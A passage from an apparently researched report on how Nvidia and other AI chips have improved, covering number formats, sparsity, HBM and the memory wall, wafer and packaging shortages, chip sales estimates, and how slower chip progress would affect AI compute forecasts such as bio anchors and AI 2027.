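| Shorter number formats | 16× | 4.0 | 32× |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5× | 3.6 | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 1.3 | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 1.0 | 2× |
| Larger total die area | – | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 10 | 4,800× |

**Number formats.** The K20X used 32-bit numbers, while the H100 can use 8-bit ones and the B200 4-bit ones. Neural networks tolerate the rounding well. A multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so shorter numbers save a lot of space and energy. On a 45 nm process, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers took 3.1 picojoules, while multiplying two 8-bit ones took 0.2. The 32-bit multiplier was 12 times as large.

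Before a processor can calculate anything, it uses energy to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules for an instruction whose arithmetic takes only 1.5. Specialised tensor-core instructions do far more arithmetic for a similar overhead, which drops from 2,000% to around 20% of the energy used for arithmetic.

**Sparsity.** Many of the numbers in a trained network are close to zero, and developers can set some of them to exactly zero with little loss of accuracy. If at least two in every group of four are zero, Nvidia's hardware can skip them and work up to twice as fast. A chip's "sparse" speed applies only to data with this pattern, while its "dense" speed applies to any data.

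Dally estimates that efficiency rose 1,250-fold from the K20X to the B200. Speed rose four times as much because the B200 also uses more power.

The thousandfold gain is one version of Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive. According to Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law*, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum coined the name. In an early version, GPUs improved 25-fold every five years. In 2024 Huang claimed a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second on the 2016 P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200.

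Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the thousandfold gain compares 16-bit calculations with 4-bit ones. The B200's figure is also for sparse data. Its dense 16-bit speed is about 2,500 trillion operations per second, which reduces the gain to about 130-fold. Part of that gain came from adding tensor cores and a second die.

Speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic gives a rough idea of progress without these special methods. Nvidia lists 130 trillion operations a second for its latest GPU, Rubin, which is 33 times the speed of the K20X from more than 13 years earlier. Smaller transistors could have increased this speed further, but Nvidia used most of the additional transistors for tensor cores.

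### Four generations at one precision

Comparing dense 16-bit speeds excludes the gains from shorter number formats and sparsity. The A100's speed and power figures come from slides for a talk to the computing society ACM. The B200 column describes the version that Nvidia sells in its largest racks; a 1,000-watt version is about 10% slower.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
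| TSMC process | 7 nm | 5 nm family | 5 nm family | 3 nm |
| Large processor dies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors (billions) | 54 | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| Power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | – |
| Dense 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 312 | 990 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Speed per watt (trillion FLOP/s) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 | – |
| Speed per billion transistors (trillion FLOP/s) | 5.8 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 11.9 |

From the A100 to the H100, speed rose 3.2-fold while the number of transistors rose only 1.5-fold. The H100 has a faster clock, and its tensor cores work on larger matrices. After that, speed per transistor stopped rising. Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 because it has 4.2 times as many transistors. It has two dies instead of one, and each holds 2.1 times as many transistors as the H100's single die.

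The results differ at 8 bits, where Nvidia has concentrated its recent design work. The H100 does about 2,000 trillion dense operations a second, the B200 5,000 trillion and Rubin 17,500 trillion, which makes Rubin nearly nine times as fast as the H100. The second die and the denser process again account for a factor of 4.2. Design accounts for the remaining factor of 2.1 by making better use of each transistor, so it contributed only about one of the three doublings in speed.

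The choice of format also explains some large advertised gains. At Rubin's launch, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported that the chip had five times Blackwell's performance at running AI models. That figure compares Rubin's 4-bit speed with sparse data, 50,000 trillion operations per second, to Blackwell's 4-bit speed with dense data, 10,000 trillion. When both chips use dense data, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast at 4 bits and only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits.

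From the H100 to Rubin, the efficiency of Nvidia's AI chips rose at least 2.3-fold in four years, or about 23% a year. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to 11.3 kilowatts and performs 0.7 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt, compared with 1.6 trillion for Rubin. Nvidia's specifications give no power rating for the Rubin chip alone, so its figure is based on 40,000 chips in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2,500 watts each, including a share of the other equipment. The true gain is somewhat larger, because the H100 figure leaves out equipment outside the server.

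### Which gains can happen again?

Chip designers can't shorten number formats much further. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, so going from 4 bits to one would make it at most four times faster, even if neural networks still worked with one-bit numbers. Epoch AI thinks chip designers had used up most of the easy gains by 2025.

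Better formats can still make short numbers more accurate. Dally favours logarithmic formats, in which each value differs from the next by a similar percentage. In his 4-bit example, the worst rounding error is 9%, compared with 33% for whole numbers. The smaller error could make 4-bit arithmetic usable for more tasks, but it wouldn't repeat the gain from moving from 32 bits to 4.

Specialised instructions have also delivered most of the energy savings they can. If overhead is now around 20% of the energy of the arithmetic, removing all of it would save only about a sixth of the total. Sparsity could provide another doubling, but only if three-quarters of the numbers were zero instead of half, and it gets harder to remove numbers without making the model worse.

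Nvidia has freed some chip space for AI by cutting other functions. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's GPUs used to have many units for it. The B300 of 2025 has very few, and AMD's best GPU of that year was about 63 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic. Because so few of these units remain, Nvidia can gain little more space by removing them.

Dies can't get much bigger either, because each one is already close to the largest area a lithography machine can print. Adding a second die increases speed, but it also increases cost and power use, so it doesn't directly improve speed per dollar or per watt. Neither does raising the power limit. Four dies may also be difficult to build. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* relays reports that Nvidia cancelled a four-die version of Rubin for technical reasons.

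Dally is more optimistic. In 2024 he expected about another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. Sparsity and number formats can supply little of that gain, so much of it would have to come from moving data more efficiently.

### Joining dies and memory in one package

Nvidia had already put two dies on one board in the K80 of 2014, but they communicated through a fairly slow switch. The B200's two dies sit side by side in one package, and the link between them carries 10 terabytes (trillion bytes) a second. That is more than the 8 terabytes a second the B200's main memory supplies, so software can treat the two dies as a single GPU.

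The package also contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another beside the processor. The short distance leaves room for thousands of fine wires, far more than a memory chip elsewhere on the board would have. Nvidia adopted HBM in 2016 with the P100, whose bandwidth of 0.73 terabytes a second was more than twice the best of the previous generation.

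Shrinking the processor's transistors doesn't by itself make HBM faster. Much of HBM's improvement comes from wider connections and taller stacks. HBM4, the version in Rubin, has twice as many data connections as its predecessor. Nvidia says this helps raise bandwidth to as much as 22 terabytes a second, 2.8 times Blackwell's, though its specification page lists 19.2. HBM is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and Epoch AI thinks it was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

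### Why memory limits AI chips

Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth, a gap engineers call the memory wall. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues found, 16-bit arithmetic speed rises about 130-fold in a decade, while memory bandwidth rises less than 8-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found the same pattern in its own data, with bandwidth doubling only every 4.1 years.

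It matters most when a language model writes its answer. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Take a model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, running on one H100 for one user:

- The parameters take up 70 gigabytes. At 3.4 terabytes a second, reading them takes 21 milliseconds.
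- Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition, or 140 billion operations in all. At 2,000 trillion a second, these take 0.07 milliseconds.

The chip can produce at most about 49 tokens a second, and its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling their speed would not noticeably increase that rate.

The usual remedy is batching, in which the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for many users' requests. With about 290 requests at a time, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading. However, the chip also stores intermediate results for the earlier text in each conversation, and it can't share those between users. In long conversations, reading these results can take up most of the bandwidth. Large batches also make each user wait longer. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off between cost per token and speed,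 accounting for arithmetic, memory bandwidth and the network between chips.

Training and processing a user's prompt depend less on memory bandwidth, because both handle many tokens at once and so get more use out of each parameter they read.

The next table shows each chip's dense speed divided by its memory bandwidth. A higher number means the chip has to do more arithmetic on each byte it reads from memory to keep its circuits busy.

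| | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 2 | 3.4 | 8 | 22 |
| 16-bit operations per byte | 160 | 290 | 310 | 180 |
| 8-bit operations per byte | 310 | 580 | 630 | 800 |

Rubin has narrowed the gap at 16 bits but not at 8 bits, where its arithmetic improved even more than its memory. Keeping more data in SRAM on the processor would reduce the need for bandwidth, but SRAM cells have hardly shrunk since 2020.

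Memory and the links between chips have improved so much that measuring arithmetic alone now understates progress at running models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported a new index that accounts for arithmetic, memory and the links between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Is manufacturing a minor factor?

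Dally thinks designers' inventions matter much more than smaller transistors. By the usual reading of his figures, manufacturing supplied only 1.3 of ten doublings. Rahman gives more weight to manufacturing, and credits both rising transistor counts and specialised design.

The increase in transistor density is a good reason to doubt Dally's factor of 2.5. The H100 has ten times as many transistors as GM200, Nvidia's 28 nm processor of 2015, on a die only about a third larger, so manufacturing increased density more than sevenfold. Dally's slides don't explain how he arrived at 2.5, but it is more plausible as the reduction in energy per operation than as the increase in transistors.

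The factor of 16 for number formats also looks too high as a measure of speed, since going from 32 bits to 8 usually makes Nvidia's chips only about 4 times as fast. The remaining factor of 4 would then have to come from something else. If it came from manufacturing and chip size, their combined factor would rise from 2.5 to 10, which happens to match the tenfold increase in transistors, and they would account for 3.3 of the ten doublings. The gain could also be divided in other ways, because the causes depend on one another. Tensor cores, for example, are most useful when a chip has room for many of them.

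If the H100 were built on the old process, at GM200's density, its 80 billion transistors would cover about 6,000 mm², or at least seven of the largest dies a factory can print. Rubin's transistors would need about 30 such dies. The silicon wouldn't necessarily be ruinously expensive, since a 28 nm transistor probably cost less than twice as much as a 5 nm one. Electricity would be a bigger problem. If the factor of 2.5 does measure energy per operation, the 700-watt H100 would need about 1,750 watts. Moving data would also take more energy, because the data would have to travel further, often from one die to another. Dally estimates that fetching a number takes 5 picojoules from nearby SRAM but 50 from SRAM elsewhere on the chip.

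Smaller transistors also let designers trade speed for efficiency. Dally describes a tiny Nvidia test chip, built on TSMC's 5 nm process, that does 96 trillion 4-bit operations a second per watt on sparse data. That is nearly six times the B200's efficiency, although the figure excludes main memory. The chip reaches this efficiency at 0.46 volts, its lowest operating voltage, where its clock presumably runs at about 150 MHz instead of its maximum of 1,760 MHz. At that speed, a designer would need about 12 times as many of these circuits to match the work they do per second at full speed, and they would all have to fit in the package.

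## How much of the growth in AI compute comes from better chips?

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If chips improve by 36% to 62% a year, better chips account for between a third and a half of that growth. For Nvidia's recent chips, the gain in computing power per die, per watt or per dollar accounts for only about a quarter to a third of it. The rest comes from using more silicon and electricity and spending more money. In 2026, wafers and memory were too scarce to meet demand.

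### How fast AI compute is growing

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI computing capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

An earlier estimate, from Epoch AI's *AI chip production* in January 2026, was 3.3× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. Its headline describes total capacity, but the trend was also fitted to quarterly sales. This estimate is higher mainly because it starts in 2022 and so includes the surge of 2023. The January data already showed the slower pace. Sales rose from the equivalent of 0.92 million H100s in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.89 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 2.6× a year.

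Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on dense 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from financial reports. For Nvidia, it splits the reported revenue among the different chips, then divides each chip's share by its price. For example, $13.8 billion of H100 sales in a quarter, at an average price of $25,000, means about 550,000 chips. Nvidia has also disclosed some shipment totals, which provide a check on the estimates. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and has to assume a profit margin. The estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain.

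Most of the confidence intervals span a factor of about two. This matters less for growth than for totals, since an estimate that is always 30% too high still gives the right growth rate. Errors that change over time are more serious, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records two large corrections. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after new disclosures from Amazon. In January, it revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and how quickly Google had moved to newer TPUs. This raised the TPUs' estimated computing power by 36% but their estimated number by only 5%, so a wrong guess about which models a company sold mostly distorts the estimated computing power per chip.

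The data also count chips sold, which may take months to install, and leave out smaller chip designers. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin, which had brought in no recognised revenue by the end of July 2026.

Rubin will make the growth rate harder to interpret because its improvement depends heavily on the number format, a choice that Epoch AI says usually makes little difference. Replacing a B200 with a Rubin increases capacity by 250% at 8 bits, the measure Epoch AI uses, but by only 60% at 16 bits.

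### More chips or better chips?

Total growth is the growth in the number of chips multiplied by the growth in computing power per chip. Because the two multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by doublings, or logarithms:

share from better chips = log(improvement per chip) / log(total growth)

The first two rows of the table combine Epoch AI's 2.5× with the two estimates of 16-bit progress from the previous section. The third row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which measured both factors directly.

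| Source of the chip trend | Improvement per chip, per year | Growth in number of chips, per year | Share from better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman | 1.36× | 1.84× | 34% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 1.62× | 1.54× | 53% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 1.6× | 1.6× | 50% |

The supercomputer study fitted its trends to 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest when they started running, between 2019 and early 2025. The largest had about 28,000 chips in early 2019, and xAI's Colossus had 200,000 by March 2025. The study's wider dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the fastest machines tend to use the newest chips, so half is probably a high estimate of the share of growth that comes from better chips across the whole industry.

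The same study shows that better chips also cost more and used more power. The hardware cost of the leading machines rose 1.9× a year and their power needs 2.0×. The number of chips rose 1.6× a year, so the cost per chip rose about 19% a year and the power per chip about 25%. Computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3× a year (2.5 / 1.9), which accounts for 30% of the growth in computing power. Energy efficiency rose 1.34× a year, which accounts for about 32%.

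The first two rows are also weak because they use trends in the chips that companies released, rather than the changing mix of chips that people bought. Epoch AI's January sales data allow a direct count. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the number of AI chips sold per quarter rose from 1.75 million to 2.70 million, a factor of 1.5, while the average chip sold became 2.7 times as powerful. By this count, better chips supplied 70% of the growth.

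Part of the reason is that small chips made up less of later sales. Nearly a quarter of the chips sold in early 2024 were Google's TPU v5e, which is about a fifth as fast as the H100, and none were sold in the later quarter. But Nvidia's sales alone give almost the same result, because by late 2025 most of what it sold was Blackwell, which has two large dies in each package. Counting each package as one chip makes the second die look like an improvement in quality, although it takes just as much silicon as the first.

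The next table divides the growth in Nvidia's sales over those six quarters in four ways. In total, the computing power it sold per quarter rose 4.2-fold.

| What we count | Growth in quantity | Growth in computing power per unit | Share from better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 1.5× | 2.8× | 72% |
| Large dies | 2.8× | 1.5× | 28% |
| Watts (power ratings) | 2.9× | 1.4× | 26% |
| Dollars | 2.6× | 1.6× | 34% |

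Even the 28% attributed to better dies is too high. In early 2024, a fifth of Nvidia's chips were H20s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American limits on exports to China. By late 2025 few were H20s, which raised the average power per die. Excluding H20s, the average die became only 1.25 times as powerful, and better dies accounted for 15% of the growth.

Smaller transistors had little to do with Nvidia's growth in this period, because the H100 and Blackwell both use versions of TSMC's 5 nm process. They contributed more the year before. From the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2023, Nvidia's quarterly sales of computing power rose 5.8-fold. It sold 2.7 times as many chips, and each was on average 2.2 times as powerful, as buyers switched from the A100, made on a 7 nm process, to the H100. Both chips have a single large die, so the increase in power per chip was also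 an increase per die, and it supplied 44% of the growth. The denser process explains only part of that increase, since speed rose much more than the number of transistors.

Better chips therefore contribute in jumps, and their average contribution depends on which generations the period includes. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% while their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI. Better chips supplied about 28% of the increase in computing power.

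### What limits the number of chips?

An AI chip needs logic dies from an advanced factory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and packaging to join them. Buyers then need electricity, buildings and money. The table gives recent figures for each of these limits.

| Limit | Recent figure | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers | 160,000–175,000 a month at TSMC in the second quarter of 2026 | Just under 60% in 2026 |
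| Advanced packaging | 90,000–110,000 wafers a month at TSMC expected by the end of 2026 | 80–85% in late 2025 |
| HBM | Makers effectively sold out in May 2026 | Nearly all in late 2025 |
| EUV machines | ASML plans 30% more capacity for ordinary EUV machines in 2027 | No public figure |
| Electricity | Over 10 gigawatts for the AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025, before overheads | – |
| Money | AI investment approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 | – |

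Packaging was the first of these to run short. TSMC's main method, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic dies and HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. In late 2024 and early 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). That capacity grew quickly, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to analysts' figures collected in Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

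It is less clear whether packaging is still a problem. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog post, calls packaging the tighter constraint and puts its capacity growth at 80% a year through 2027. The figures in Epoch AI's methodology imply growth of only about 43% in 2026. Epoch AI's account of an easing shortage is better documented, but its consumption data end in 2025.

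Memory became the main limit in 2025. Chips such as Nvidia's B300, which has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) compared with the H200's 141, used up supply as fast as manufacturers could add it. Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares* found that HBM rose from 52% of the four companies' spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13–14%. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

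**Advanced wafers** were easier to get in 2024 and 2025, when the four companies used only about 11% of them and could outbid phone makers for more. That changed as AI chips moved to 3 nm. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) listed 3 nm wafers among the main constraints on AI. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, forecasts that AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm output will rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

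These shares show why AI can't keep taking capacity from phones for long. Going from 60% to 86% gives AI 1.4 times as many wafers, but going from 86% to 100% would give it only 1.16 times as many. After that, AI's supply can grow only as fast as total wafer output. The shares aren't directly comparable with the 11%, which includes 5 nm wafers and counts only four companies' AI chips.

TSMC already sends wafers to other factories for some of the steps so that its 3 nm factories can produce more than their normal capacity. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) reported, citing supply-chain sources, that output still fell short of orders and that TSMC planned to raise 3 nm prices by up to 15%.

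New factories take years to build and equip. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3 nm factory in Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, according to 张. Its second Arizona factory is already built but won't reach volume production until the third quarter of 2027, because installing and adjusting the machines takes a long time. Output of 2 nm wafers should double in 2027, according to 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026). This could indirectly help AI companies if phone makers move to 2 nm and free up some 3 nm capacity.

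TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, which covers the same earnings call. Advanced output has grown much faster. Epoch AI's estimates add up to about 2.5 million 3 and 5 nm wafers worldwide in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, a rise of about 50%. Some of that rise may reflect higher prices rather than more wafers, because the method divides TSMC's revenue by a fixed price per wafer. Even the full 50% is well below the growth in the number of Nvidia's dies, which roughly doubled each year over the six quarters in the table above.

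The supply of EUV machines limits production of both logic and memory chips, and TSMC says that chipmaking equipment is in short supply. ASML won't have extra capacity until 2027, and chipmakers will still have to install each machine before it can print wafers. They could also make more AI chips by switching existing machines from phone chips, but as with wafers, this would be a one-off gain.

### Electricity and money

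By the end of 2025 the world had bought AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* says they would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Servers, networks and cooling roughly double that. The chips Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025 had a combined power rating of about 1.3 gigawatts, so its customers needed around 2.5 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity to run them.

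Building a data centre takes longer than buying the chips for it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a large GPU purchase takes about half a year and a new data centre takes one to two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a build time of 2.1 years for sites of around a gigawatt. Companies therefore have to commit to buildings and power connections well before they know which chips they will install.

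*Trends in AI Supercomputers* predicts that electricity will become the main constraint on the largest machines. If past trends continue, the leading supercomputer will need 9 gigawatts in 2030, more than any existing industrial site uses. Companies can reduce the power needed at any one site by spreading a training run across several.

Across the industry, chips seem to have been scarcer than power in 2026. TSMC told investors in October that it had checked its customers' finances, building progress and access to electricity, and that demand still exceeded supply. It said supply would be even tighter in 2027. TSMC benefits if investors believe this, but it is also spending tens of billions of dollars on new factories that would stand idle if it were wrong.

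Money may run short before electricity does. AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A June 2026 projection listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle exceeding the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding.

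### How a denser node eases these limits

A denser node lets manufacturers get more computing power from each scarce wafer. Nvidia's Rubin, made on a 3 nm process, has the same number of large dies as the B200 but 1.6 times its 16-bit speed. A million Rubins therefore supply as much 16-bit computing power as 1.6 million B200s, using 1.2 million fewer large dies and 600,000 fewer packages. The saving is larger at 8 bits, but much of it comes from the chip's design.

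According to SemiAnalysis's figures, moving a quarter of the 3 nm wafers meant for smartphones to AI would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubins. At 8 bits, these would match roughly 6 million H100s, or 40% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. At 16 bits, they would match 2.8 million H100s.

Computing power per EUV machine rises less than computing power per wafer when the denser process needs more exposures. The dies also cost more, but they remain a small part of an AI chip's cost.

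Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, but would have needed about 1.7 gigawatts to reach the same speed at the efficiency of the leading machines in 2019. Smaller transistors account for only part of that difference.

Better chips reduce the need for memory less than the need for other inputs, because designers tend to add HBM along with computing power. The B300 has 2.5 times the H200's 8-bit speed but also twice its memory, so it needs only about 19% less HBM for a given amount of computing. While HBM is the tightest limit, a denser logic process can't raise the output of AI computing by much more than that unless designers accept less memory per unit of speed.

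## What happens to AI compute forecasts if chip progress slows?

If chip progress slows while spending on AI chips is still growing rapidly, AI compute would reach forecast levels only a few years late. Once spending flattens, almost all growth in compute would come from better chips, so slower progress could cause delays of decades. Forecasters make similar assumptions about how fast chips improve, but disagree more about how long spending can keep growing rapidly.

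### How forecasters calculate compute

A forecast of the computing that goes into training an AI model usually multiplies four things:

total FLOP = spending on chips × FLOP/s per dollar × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. For example, $1 billion buys about 31,000 of Nvidia's B200s at $32,000 each, with a combined peak speed of 7.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 16 bits. At a third of that speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

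Utilisation can't exceed 100%, and no company wants to wait many years for a model. Long-range forecasts therefore depend mainly on spending and price-performance.

Forecasters can also start from supply, multiplying the area of AI silicon that factories produce by its computing power per square millimetre. The two methods should agree in the long run but can differ for years. For example, if Nvidia cut its prices, a dollar would buy more computing even though the chips were no better.

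### Three forecasts and their record

| Forecast | Improvement in chips | Growth in spending or production |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) | 1.32× a year per dollar | Largest training run costs $1 billion by 2025 |
| AI 2027 (April 2025) | 1.35× a year per unit of chip area | 1.65× a year in chip area |
| Europe 2031 (2026) | Not separated out | 2.2× a year, falling to 1.25× by 2031 |

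Cotra's report used guesses based on the human brain and on evolution to estimate when training an AI as capable as a person would become affordable. It assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, the blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model was little more than the assumption that Moore's law would continue. The objection is stronger for distant dates, because halving every 2.5 years makes computing four times cheaper after five years but about 4,000 times cheaper after thirty.

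The hardware assumption has held up well so far. Astral Codex Ten found that Cotra's forecasts of both spending and price-performance were close. Cotra expected a dollar to buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025. A rough estimate from the prices of the H100 and B200 gives 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, or one and a half to three times what Cotra expected. This estimate assumes that the chips last three years, that they run at one-third utilisation, and that all other costs together equal the price of the chips.

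*AI 2027* is a scenario about rapid AI progress. Its hardware supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), starts with supply. It projects that chip performance will improve 1.35× a year and chip production will grow 1.65× a year. Together, these would increase the world's AI compute about 2.25× a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Several of these numbers can now be checked against what has happened since.

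| | Dean's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100 equivalents | 16 million running, 20 million sold |
| Electricity for AI at the end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | Roughly 20–30 gigawatts |
| Speed of Nvidia's Rubin at 16 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| AI's share of advanced wafers | At most about 40% of 3 and 5 nm capacity by 2027 | Nearly 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 |

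Dean's forecast of the total was very accurate, judging by Epoch AI's count of the chips sold and running. But those chips needed more electricity than Dean expected, which suggests that more of the growth came from the number of chips and less from their efficiency. Dean also expected that a 3 nm process would make Rubin 1.7 times as fast as the B200, before allowing for larger dies and other changes. The transistor count rose by a factor of 1.6, but Nvidia put much of its design effort into 8-bit arithmetic instead.

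Dean thought wafers were very unlikely to limit chip production before 2028, but that its growth would then fall from 1.65× to about 1.25× a year. The shares in the table's last row aren't directly comparable, but 3 nm wafers were already scarce in 2026, so that part of the slowdown may come early.

Europe 2031 is a scenario about Europe's position in AI that builds on the AI 2027 forecast. Its *Compute Forecast* projects that AI data-centre capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. It attributes the slowdown in growth mainly to the supply of EUV machines. Because the forecast is in gigawatts, it doesn't include the extra computing power from improvements in energy efficiency. With capacity growing 1.25× a year, computing power would grow 1.6× a year if efficiency kept rising by 30% a year, but only 1.25× if chips stopped improving.

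### A model in which GPUs stop improving

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to predict when GPUs would reach their limit. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* describes their model, which they fitted to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It estimates a GPU's speed at 32 bits, without tensor cores, from two variables:

FLOP/s ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁰ × cores^0.92 / (process size)^0.40

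Doubling the number of cores makes a GPU about 1.9 times as fast, while halving the process size (the nanometre figure in the node's name) makes it about 1.3 times as fast. Smaller transistors also increase speed indirectly by making room for more cores.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed that process size would keep falling at its historical rate until it hit a physical limit, probably between 0.7 and 3 nm. Designers could then keep adding cores by using fewer transistors in each, until the cores became too simple to work well. The median dates for reaching these limits were 2030 for process size and 2033 for cores. GPUs would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

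The model's main weakness is that it relies on node names, which no longer measure transistors. TSMC's names went from 5 nm in 2020 to 2 nm in late 2025, halving about every 4.2 years. That is slightly faster than the 4.8 years in the model's data, so shrinking is on schedule by the model's measure. But logic density rose only 1.9-fold, when it would have risen more than sixfold if the names were real lengths.

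The model's 0.7 nm limit has the same problem. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu chose it because researchers had built a transistor with a fin about that wide, not much wider than a silicon atom. But imec's roadmap includes generations named A5, A3 and A2 (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 nm), which would fall below the limit even though their gate pitches would still be around 40 nm.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu knew that process size was a proxy, and defended it by showing that it had closely followed the smallest dimension of a transistor, either gate length or fin width. That makes it reasonable for predicting when a fin gets too thin, but density depends on pitch. Using density instead would probably have led them to forecast slower progress in the 2020s and a less abrupt end in the 2030s.

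The predicted end dates can't be tested yet, because the range begins in 2027. Rubin's 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is already above the bottom of the predicted range for the final speed, but Rubin has two large dies, and each die alone is still below that level. Reaching the top of the range would take another 7.7-fold increase in speed, or about eight years at the model's 2.7-year doubling time for top GPUs.

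This ceiling also matters less for AI than it appears to, because the model leaves out tensor cores and stacked chips. Rubin's tensor cores do about 30 times as many operations per second at 16 bits as the chip does in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

The model's price estimate is also unsuitable for forecasts. It gives 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar for the final GPUs, but that is the total one GPU would perform in three years (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 95 million seconds). For a GPU that costs $10,000, the figure per dollar should be 10,000 times lower.

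### Three routes to a thousandfold increase

The effect of a chip slowdown depends on what else is growing. Suppose we want to know when the AI computing power sold each year will reach 1,000 times today's amount.

- **Current growth continues.** Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts growth at about 2.5× a year since 2024. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes ln 1,000 / ln 2.5, or about 7.5 years.
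- **Chips stop improving, but their number keeps growing as fast.** If better chips contribute 1.35× a year, the number of chips grows by 2.5 / 1.35, or about 1.85× a year. The increase then takes about 11 years. If better chips contribute 1.6×, it takes more than 15.
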